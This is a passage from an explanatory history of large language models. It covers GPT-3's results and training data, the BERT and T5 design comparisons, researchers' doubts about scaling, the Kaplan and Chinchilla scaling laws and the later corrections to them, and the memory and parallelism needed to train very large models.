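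Results on the standard benchmarks fell between these extremes. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 71.2 percent correctly in the few-shot setting, compared with 60.5 percent for the best fine-tuned model that also had no documents to search. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly better than a fine-tuned BERT at 69.0 but far below the record of 89.0. In 2020, a developer who needed the highest score on a particular task would usually still have fine-tuned a model.

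GPT-3 was more clearly ahead in writing. The researchers gave each model three news articles as examples and had it write a fourth from a headline, then asked about 80 people per model to tell the generated articles from real ones. The participants were right 76 percent of the time for the smallest model and 52 percent for the largest, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the examples, GPT-3 often treated the first sentence of a news story as a tweet and wrote replies to it.

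It was unclear whether the model learned a new task from the prompt or only recognised one from its training. Brown and colleagues defined in-context learning broadly enough to cover both. The symbol task suggests learning, since such strings are probably rare on the web and the model could seldom solve it without examples. Recognition is a more natural explanation for translation, which occurs in the training text. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) cites later research on the question, including one paper that likens in-context learning to gradient descent, the usual training method, and another that traces it to properties of the training data.

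### GPT-3's training text

GPT-2's 40 gigabytes were too little for a model of this size, so OpenAI went back to Common Crawl and filtered it by program. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019. They trained a simple classifier to tell good reference text, such as the Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and books, from unfiltered pages. The classifier gave each page a score s between 0 and 1, and a random draw then decided whether to keep the page. Their formula makes the chance of keeping it

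(2 − s)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42 percent chance, one with 0.5 had less than 3 percent, and one with 0 had 0.2 percent. The draw let in a few pages unlike the reference text, which kept some variety. The team also removed documents that largely repeated others. About 570 gigabytes remained, and they added four smaller collections of higher quality:

| Source | Size in tokens | Share of training | Average passes |
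|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 billion | 60% | 0.44 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 billion | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books, first collection | 12 billion | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books, second collection | 55 billion | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% | 3.4 |

GPT-3's training went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. By word count, 93 percent of the training text was English.

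A training set this large can easily contain the answers to the tests. The team tried to remove every passage that shared 13 words in a row with a test set, but a bug left some of them in, and training the model again would have cost too much. Instead they scored GPT-3 separately on the test questions that did not overlap with the training text, and most results hardly changed. They marked a few results as doubtful and left out several language-modelling tests that were almost entirely in the training text.

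### What changed and what grew

| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| Context window, tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training text | Books | Pages linked from Reddit | Filtered web pages, books, Wikipedia |
| Training compute, FLOP | About 7 × 10¹⁹ (estimate) | Not published | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Way of doing a task | Fine-tuning | Text in the prompt, sometimes with examples | Text in the prompt, with a systematic test of examples |

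Training compute grew about 4,500-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3, because the number of parameters grew about 1,500-fold and the number of training tokens only about 3-fold. The GPT-1 and GPT-3 papers appeared 23 months apart, so compute doubled roughly every two months.

The changes in method were much smaller. GPT-1 joined two existing ideas, GPT-2 dropped fine-tuning and used more varied text, and GPT-3 added better filtering and a thorough study of prompts with examples. The smallest GPT-3 model gives an idea of what these changes could do without scale. It had about as many parameters as GPT-1, was trained with an estimated three times the compute, and included all the later improvements, but it added two-digit numbers correctly only 2 percent of the time.

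## Why language researchers did not back scaled GPT-style models before 2020

Four months after GPT-1, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, a transformer that beat GPT-1 on every task they compared. BERT uses the encoder half of the 2017 design, in which each token can attend to tokens on both sides, while GPT-1 uses the decoder half.

Without the decoder's mask, the input would include the word the network had to predict, so Devlin and colleagues hid some of the words instead. In the Woolf sentence, BERT might have to fill in "depends" in "Intellectual freedom ____ upon material things", using the words on both sides. GPT-1 would have to predict it from "Intellectual freedom" alone.

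BERT was trained to predict a random 15 percent of the tokens in each text. The training program replaced 80 percent of these with a special blank token and 10 percent with a random token, and left the rest unchanged. It did not blank them all because the blank never appears in later tasks, and the model should not come to depend on it. BERT was also trained to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text.

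This training suits classification, because a classifier has the complete text from the start. In "the bank was muddy", the last word shows what kind of bank it is. Unlike GPT-1's vector for "bank", BERT's can include that clue. But BERT learns to predict only 15 percent of the tokens it reads, while a left-to-right model learns from nearly all of them. BERT is also poorly suited to writing, because it returns exactly one result per input token.

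Neither drawback showed in the scores on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks with a public ranking. The larger BERT scored 80.5 and GPT-1 scored 72.8. The larger BERT had 340 million parameters, nearly three times as many as GPT-1, but a smaller BERT with 110 million also outscored GPT-1, averaging 79.6 on eight of the tasks compared with 75.1.

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on Wikipedia as well as books, so they also trained a left-to-right model on the same text. The table compares that model with a version of BERT trained only to predict hidden words.

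| Task | Hidden words | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Is a film review favourable? (SST-2) | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Find the answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.9 | 77.8 |

The left-to-right model nearly equals the bidirectional one on film reviews, but it is about ten points worse at finding answers and nine points worse at matching sentences. In 2020, GPT-3 had far more parameters but still had trouble comparing two pieces of text.

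### Two controlled comparisons

A year after BERT, Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google compared the designs more thoroughly in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5. They trained each design with about the same compute and then fine-tuned it on each task. They used two kinds of pretraining, next-token prediction and "denoising", in which the model writes out short runs of missing tokens.

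| Design | Pretraining | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | Denoising | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Encoder-decoder, both halves sharing parameters | Denoising | 82.8 | 80.6 | 70.7 |
| Decoder-only, input readable in both directions | Denoising | 81.8 | 78.9 | 68.1 |
| Decoder-only, input readable in both directions | Next token | 79.7 | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| Decoder-only, GPT style | Next token | 73.8 | 53.8 | 56.5 |

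The standard encoder-decoder has twice as many parameters as the decoder-only models, because each half processes only part of the text. The extra parameters hardly affect the result, since a version whose halves share parameters scores almost as high. Most of the GPT-style model's deficit on GLUE comes from the mask. Letting the decoder read the input in both directions, with the same parameters and next-token training, raised its score by six points. Ten repeated runs of the standard model differed by only about a quarter of a point, so chance can't explain the gap.

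The T5 experiment measured models after fine-tuning, whereas GPT-2 and GPT-3 did tasks without it. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained decoder-only models of 4.8 billion parameters and encoder-decoders of 11 billion on 168 billion tokens, again with similar compute. They tested the models on unfamiliar tasks both before and after fine-tuning them on a mixture of other tasks.

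Before fine-tuning, the GPT-style model was best. It averaged 44.2 percent on a collection of about 30 datasets, compared with 39.9 for an encoder-decoder that had also learned to continue text and about 33 for guessing. Models trained to fill in hidden words scored only slightly better than guessing. After fine-tuning, an encoder-decoder trained to fill in hidden words beat the GPT-style model by 51.3 percent to 50.4 on the first collection and by 60.6 to 51.4 on a second collection of 11 datasets.

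The first collection suits GPT-style models better than the second because of some of its tasks, especially LAMBADA, in which a model supplies a passage's last word. Neither collection tests long answers or conversation, and Wang and colleagues warned that the winning encoder-decoder might be unsuitable for open-ended writing. Still, their results do not support the idea that researchers in 2018 and 2019 overlooked a plainly better design. The GPT style was better for models used without fine-tuning, and in 2019 such models did most tasks badly.

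### Benchmarks, budgets and publication

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) measured progress mainly by benchmarks such as GLUE. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 researchers for a 2025 oral history. One of them, Julian Michael, recalled that many people dropped their projects when BERT came out and that scores then rose much faster than expected. Samuel Bowman, a co-author of GLUE, often checked the entries on its leaderboard and noticed that more and more of them used old or simple ideas at a larger scale.

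Researchers did scale up their models, but they mostly chose designs that did well after fine-tuning. A model that works from a prompt is unlikely to rank high on a benchmark where its competitors are fine-tuned. Even GPT-3 scored far below the SuperGLUE record, and its scores on standard tests gave little indication of how well it could write. A different benchmark would not have changed much in 2019, however, because GPT-2's results without fine-tuning were mostly poor.

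BERT was also cheaper to work with. Once Google had released the trained model, anyone could reproduce the fine-tuning results in at most an hour on one of Google's TPU chips or a few hours on a GPU. A doctoral student could do useful work that way, but no ordinary university group could afford to train a model like GPT-3, which cost about $5 million to train according to a 2020 estimate. Cost explains the universities' choices but not those of Google and DeepMind, which had the computers and the staff.

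In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former DeepMind employee blames the company's incentives. DeepMind's earlier successes had clear targets, such as winning at Go or predicting protein shapes, but no score would have marked GPT-3 as finished. Conference reviewers often rejected engineering papers for lack of novelty, so an organisation that valued publications in leading venues had little reason to spend heavily on a larger version of a known model. Few of the researchers behind GPT-3 had the usual academic record in machine learning. This is one insider's view in hindsight, but it fits the evidence better than a shortage of hardware does.

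### Doubts about understanding and further gains

Some linguists objected in principle to the idea that a program could learn language by predicting text. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about a highly intelligent octopus that picks up the patterns in people's messages. According to Quanta Magazine's summary, the octopus could reproduce these patterns fluently without ever understanding what life on land was like. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on the form of language likewise has no access to meaning.

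"Climbing towards NLU" came too late to have held anyone back before 2020, although Bender had been having the same argument on Twitter for some time, partly about BERT. The paper's thought experiment also gives no reason to expect a larger model to write poorly, since the octopus in it writes fluently. A company could therefore accept the argument and still build GPT-3. The argument probably had more influence on what academics considered worth studying than on what the large laboratories built.

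More researchers doubted that the gains would continue, including people who liked large models. Bowman described the general assumption as "Transformers aren't going to get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs." Researchers had had similar doubts about the transformer itself in 2017. Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, remembered his research team dismissing it as a flash in the pan. When Jakob Uszkoreit presented it at a Google workshop, most of the audience concluded that it was a collection of hacks.

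John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later led the creation of ChatGPT, also had doubts. He told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that he already thought scaling and pretraining were good ideas in 2019, but GPT-2 did not convince him that they would be revolutionary. He changed what he and his team worked on only after GPT-3. Schulman had inside access and already favored scaling, so it is hard to call outsiders careless for waiting as well.

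### The scaling hypothesis

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the strongest case against the doubters in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once a network design can be scaled up, as one built on self-attention can, training ever larger versions on enough varied data will produce ever more advanced behaviour without further breakthroughs in design.

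For language models, *The Scaling Hypothesis* bases the argument on what a model still gets wrong as its loss falls. Gwern measures loss in bits per character, which means using logarithms to base 2 and averaging over characters instead of tokens. The figures are rough:

| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: it treats every possible byte as equally likely |
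| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and basic punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | A few sentences at a time that sound human |
| About 0.7 | Prediction as good as a person's |

Late in training, large differences in ability hardly change a model's average loss. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned how names relate to gender has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its loss. The sentence has 73 characters, so learning this reduces the average loss by only 1/73 of a bit per character, or about 0.014 bits.

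The remaining gap between a good model and a person consists of many such errors, most of them rarer and harder to remove. The model may write that ice cream melts in a freezer, or describe a dead character as if they were still alive. To avoid these errors, it has to learn facts about the world, follow an argument and work out what people in a story want. If a model predicted every text as well as a person does, it could therefore do any written task that a person can.

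Gwern argues that a model with enough data and parameters should learn a general method for adding instead of just memorising answers. He accepts that a small network with little data will memorise, because that is the easiest way to reduce the loss. But a large collection of text has too many sums to store individually, and a general method takes less room than a table of all the answers.

Before GPT-3, Gwern found the argument unconvincing because it describes what a perfect predictor would have to know but doesn't show whether a real network could learn it. The necessary text might not exist, the network might have to be impossibly large, or it might keep memorizing facts without ever learning general methods. Gwern had expected the gains to weaken by 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and its loss was still falling about as predicted.

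GPT-3's results indicate that these doubts were wrong at that scale, but in 2019 nobody could have refuted them without training the model. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, where the new abilities would appear. Gwern attributed OpenAI's lead to conviction, and described Google Brain, Google's own AI laboratory, as too practical for such a bet, and DeepMind as believing that it first had to find the right algorithms, one part of the brain at a time. Gwern was judging both laboratories from outside, but the former DeepMind employee also thought that the outcome was far from clear in 2019 and that OpenAI was taking a large risk.

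### What researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of the field from May and June 2022. It analyses answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5 percent of those eligible. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated how many of their colleagues would.

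| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

Half the respondents also thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, which GPT-3 does not have.

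The first statement is extreme, since it covers every important problem and any computing power that might exist this century. A researcher could reject it and still want to build a larger GPT. The sample also had too many Americans, and many respondents came through Twitter. Most importantly, the survey took place two years after GPT-3. Belief in scaling probably wasn't more common before GPT-3 than after it, but the survey doesn't show how much rarer it was.

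In 2022, survey respondents thought belief in scaling was almost three times as popular as it was. Their estimates therefore do not suggest that many researchers privately believed in scaling but kept quiet because they expected their colleagues to disagree. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that he read the survey at his first conference, a few months before ChatGPT came out, and brushed off the people who expected scaling to lead to general intelligence.

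### Was the field slow?

Until February 2019, the evidence supported researchers who preferred BERT. BERT scored higher than GPT-1 at the same size, and experiments with identical training text confirmed that reading in both directions helped. In October 2019, the T5 experiments showed the same advantage for fine-tuned models.

Language researchers gave too little weight to the evidence that larger models performed better. Devlin and colleagues had trained BERT in six configurations, from 3 layers to 24, and the larger ones did better even on MRPC, a task with only 3,600 labelled examples, where accuracy rose from 79.8 to 87.8 percent. Larger versions of GPT-2 then did better on tasks for which they were given no labelled examples. These results justified at least one expensive test of a much larger GPT.

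GPT-3 appeared only 15 months after GPT-2, and OpenAI spent part of that time building and training it. Even a rival that fully trusted the GPT-2 results could hardly have beaten OpenAI by more than a year. A rival could have started before GPT-2 came out, but only on a hunch, because the published comparisons favored BERT. Researchers' disbelief probably had more effect on which laboratory built GPT-3 than on when it appeared.

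## Scaling laws and the case for spending more

A scaling law helps a laboratory estimate how much better a much larger model will be before paying to train it. The law is a formula, fitted to the results of many smaller training runs, for how a model's prediction error falls as parameters, data or compute grow. OpenAI published the best-known scaling laws in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, but researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had already made a similar case in 2017.

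### The first curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error depends on the amount of training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, and looked for the best model size for each portion. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields, the error followed a power law:

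error = α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, and α and β are constants found by fitting. On a chart with two logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, so it is easy to extend to larger values. For German-English translation, β was −0.128. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by 8.5 percent, and halving the error would have taken about 225 times as much data.

Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the measured ones lay between −0.07 and −0.35. Better architectures lowered the error without making the curve steeper. Hestness and colleagues concluded that progress in architecture often depends on "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company has more control over how much data and computing power it uses, and can use the curve to estimate how much of each a given improvement will need. This was already an argument for investing in scale, although the curves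 also showed that returns would come slowly.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied data and model size together. The core of their formula is

error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the error that remains however large both become. They fitted it to small models and used it to predict the error of models with 16 times as many parameters and 8 times as much data. On a set of photographs and a set of Wikipedia articles, the predictions were off by less than 5 percent on average. Their largest language model had only 41 million parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary, so nobody could yet tell whether such a formula would hold for a model like GPT-2.

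### OpenAI's laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with decoder-only transformers. They trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from an enlarged version of GPT-2's training text. They also varied the number of layers and attention heads, layer width, context length and batch size.

The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a model with GPT-2's 48 narrower layers. The loss depended mostly on three totals. Each formula below covers one of them and applies when the other two are not the bottleneck.

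| Quantity | Loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute, C, if well divided | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

The unit of compute in the last formula is the petaflop/s-day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The trend held as compute grew by a factor of about a hundred million. But with an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

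The most influential result was about how to divide a compute budget, C, between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens only as C^0.27. By this rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times as many tokens.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" argued that larger models learn more from each token, so a laboratory should train a very large model and stop early, with the loss still about 10 percent above where it would eventually settle. The paper estimated that this takes 65 percent less compute than reaching the same loss with a smaller model trained almost to the end, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

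GPT-3 was a severe test of the formula because it took more than 250 times as much compute as a model of 1.5 billion parameters trained for 131 billion tokens, the length of the standard run in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". Its loss fell about as predicted.

Kaplan and colleagues pointed out a weakness in their own advice on dividing the budget. It lets the amount of text grow so slowly that the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows for that much text. At least one of the formulas has to fail before then. They put this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, but warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so it was already close.

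### Chinchilla and equal growth

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind arrived at different advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best division in three ways:

1. They trained models of many sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and noted which one had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
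2. They set nine compute budgets and spent each on models of different sizes, so that a larger model got fewer tokens. Plotted against model size, the loss for each budget forms a valley, and the bottom of the valley is the best size.
3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next word of a text is never certain. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Rosenfeld and colleagues published a formula of the same form in 2019.

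To find the best division, replace D with C/(6N) and look for the N that makes L smallest. At that point

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

and the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute.

The three methods found that the best number of parameters grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 or 0.46, compared with 0.73 in 2020. A laboratory with ten times the compute should therefore make its model and its training text each about 3.2 times larger. For models the size of Chinchilla, the best ratio was about 20 training tokens per parameter.

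The third exponent was too low because of a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. The published fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The published margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Rounding the constants for publication had made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is

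L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20, in agreement with the first two methods, so fixing the mistake strengthened the original advice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found a second problem, that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differed by up to 15 percent from those a standard formula gives, but the best ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts were used.

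To test the advice, DeepMind compared two models trained with about the same compute. Gopher, an existing model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Test, percent correct | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
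| Harder school reading questions (RACE-h) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5 | 77.4 |

Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 exam subjects and worse in 4. It also took about a quarter of the computing power to run, which matters for any model with many users.

The comparison was imperfect because DeepMind had also switched to a better optimiser, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly changed the tokens and the mixture of text. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and extra precision improved results on their own, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead. A smaller experiment avoids this problem. Using 10²¹ FLOP for each, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the best size under the 2020 law, and one of 2.80 billion, close to the size they recommended themselves.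 The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### GPT-3's budget, divided again

The same arithmetic shows what OpenAI could have trained with GPT-3's compute. If D = 20N, then C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and

N = √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁰

That is a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on about 1 trillion tokens. GPT-3 had 3.4 times as many parameters but was trained on about 29% as many tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

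By contrast, the 2020 law from OpenAI's own researchers implies that GPT-3 was too small for its compute. For that compute, it gives between 300 and 500 billion parameters, depending on the batch size. The table uses 400 billion for this case and estimates each loss with the corrected DeepMind formula.

| Way of dividing the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
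|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 law | 400 billion | 130 billion | 0.044 | 0.179 | 2.04 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1 trillion | 0.091 | 0.084 | 1.99 |

The formula describes models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's tokens, so only the differences between the rows apply to GPT-3. By this estimate, limited training text added more than twice as much to GPT-3's loss as limited model size did.

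The five collections of text OpenAI had prepared for GPT-3 came to about 500 billion tokens, half of what the smaller, 51-billion-parameter model would have needed. To switch to that model, OpenAI would have had to filter more text from the web or train on its existing text about twice.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, so a developer who expects many users may train one for much longer. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes this as a shift from the cost of training to the cost of inference, or running the finished model. By 2024 some developers had gone far beyond the ratio of 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

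### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate, which sets how far each update shifts the parameters, had distorted Kaplan and colleagues' results. Developers usually raise it at the start of a run and lower it towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this schedule for runs of about 130 billion tokens. When they read off the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. This made training on less text look less effective than it was.

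Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 result and then changed one part of the set-up after another, using more than 900 training runs in all. The table gives the exponent for the best number of parameters on one of their two datasets.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close to that of 2020 | 0.84 |
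| Also counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| With a shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 |
| With the learning rate lowered to suit each run | 0.57 |
| With batch size and other settings tuned for each model size, and a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The first figure is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had first measured 0.88 and then corrected for batch size.

The last layer turns the model's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understates the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in the experiment and by about 90 percent for the smallest. The 2020 warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the best training length for some small models, so those models had to train for too long to finish it. The fixed batch of about half a million tokens also left small models with only a few hundred updates.

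All three choices distorted the results for small models much more than for large ones. This changed the slope of the line, so the error grew as researchers extended it to larger models. DeepMind's explanation was that the learning rate had not been lowered to suit each run, but correcting this made little difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two laws to the way OpenAI counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into its starting vector, because their curves looked cleaner without them. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but a model with two layers and vectors of 128 numbers has 6.4 million embedding parameters with GPT-2's vocabulary, and only about 0.4 million other parameters.

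Pearce and Song took DeepMind's formula, simulated models of the sizes OpenAI had used, and left the embeddings out of the parameter count. The exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five very small models and got an exponent of 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 leaving out the embeddings.

The two explanations overlap, since both involve leaving out parts of the model that are large only at small scale, but they differ on how much the other settings contributed. Both sets of experiments support the equal-growth advice and contradict DeepMind's explanation of the difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the 2020 error to measurements from early in training, which is close to DeepMind's account and doesn't fit these experiments well.

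### What the curves could tell an investor

A scaling law predicts loss, but to predict revenue an investor also has to guess which abilities a lower loss will bring, whether a company can turn them into a product, and what people will pay for it. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged the first uncertainty, writing that it still had to be investigated whether a lower loss leads to better results on useful tasks, and that smooth improvement in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, where the steady total doesn't show which technologies produced it.

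A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in task performance. The corrected formula predicts losses of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of only 1.3 percent, yet Chinchilla's score on the exam questions was 7.6 percentage points higher. A lower loss can also fail to improve performance on a task, as happened with GPT-3 on the WiC word-meaning task.

People who tried to predict abilities directly also had trouble. In 2021, 73 forecasters estimated on average that the best model would score 57.1 percent on the exam questions by June 2022 and 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 estimate in March 2022.

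The curves reduced the risk that a laboratory would spend millions on one training run and see the gains stop before the model reached its full size, as many researchers expected. The trend had held over a hundred-million-fold range of compute, which was good evidence that it would not stop immediately. Laboratories could therefore plan the cost of reaching a given loss much more easily, though they still had to judge how useful a model with that loss would be.

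Microsoft and OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment in July 2019, six months before the scaling laws paper, so the published laws can't have been the reason for it. Microsoft could have seen early results in private. Kaplan and colleagues say in a footnote that they had completed their work before another paper appeared, apparently the one by Rosenfeld and colleagues from September 2019, so OpenAI probably had some of its curves by that summer. Nothing in the paper indicates that OpenAI showed them to Microsoft, and Baidu's curves had already been public since 2017.

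There is better evidence that laboratories used the laws to decide how to use a compute budget they already had. Porian and colleagues write that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Hoffmann and colleagues write that a laboratory often knows its compute budget in advance, from the number of chips available and how long it can use them. Neither paper names anyone who approved a training run because of a scaling law. The laws may well have helped OpenAI raise money, but this is a guess based on how useful they would have been in conversations about funding.

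The scaling laws' effect on model design is easier to see. Between 2020 and early 2022, developers made their largest models bigger but trained them on almost the same amount of text. Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, and Gopher were each trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3. Megatron-Turing NLG, built by Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens, or about one token for every two parameters. Pearce and Song conclude that the mistaken exponent led laboratories to use vast amounts of compute inefficiently.

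## Hardware, training software and money

GPT-3 was far too big for one chip. Its 175 billion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers of two bytes each, take up 350 GB. OpenAI trained it on Nvidia V100 GPUs, which have at most 32 GB of memory each, so the parameters alone would fill 11 of them.

Training takes much more memory than that. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counted what a GPU has to hold for each parameter during training with the Adam optimiser. The gradients in the table are the numbers that back-propagation calculates, one for each parameter.

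| In memory during training | Bytes per parameter | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 16-bit | 2 | 3 GB | 350 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 3 GB | 350 GB |
| Second copy of the parameters, 32-bit | 4 | 6 GB | 700 GB |
| Adam's two running averages for each gradient | 8 | 12 GB | 1,400 GB |
| Total | 16 | 24 GB | 2,800 GB |

The GPU also has to keep the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. For GPT-2, with 32 texts of about 1,000 tokens at a time, these take another 60 GB. A program can store some of them and recalculate the rest, which cuts the 60 GB to 8 GB but adds about a third to the computation. Even so, Rajbhandari and colleagues found that ordinary training software ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on a 32 GB GPU, which made GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, slightly too big.

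Time is the other obstacle. OpenAI measured 24.6 trillion operations per second on each V100 that trained GPT-3. At that rate, one chip would have needed about 405 years to train the model.

### Dividing a model among chips

Mixed-precision training, which dates from 2017, lets each chip train a model faster. The V100 has circuits dedicated to multiplying 16-bit numbers, and the program uses them for the forward and backward passes. It also keeps a 32-bit copy of the model's weights, because 16-bit numbers are too coarse for small updates. Just above 1, 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 would leave it unchanged.

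The simplest way to train a model on many GPUs is data parallelism. Every GPU has a complete copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients and all make the same update. This works only if the model fits on one GPU, and there can't be more copies than texts in a batch, which was about 1,536 for GPT-3.

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among several GPUs. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) found a way to do this for transformers with little communication. Suppose the input to a layer's small network is (1, 2), and the first matrix has the columns (1, 1) and (0, 3). One GPU holds the first column and calculates 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Another holds the second and calculates 1 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 6. The network then applies a fixed function to each number separately, which this example skips, so neither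 GPU needs the other's result yet. If the second matrix multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 1, each GPU gets 6. They then exchange results for the first time and add them to get 12. In the attention step, each GPU handles some of the heads.

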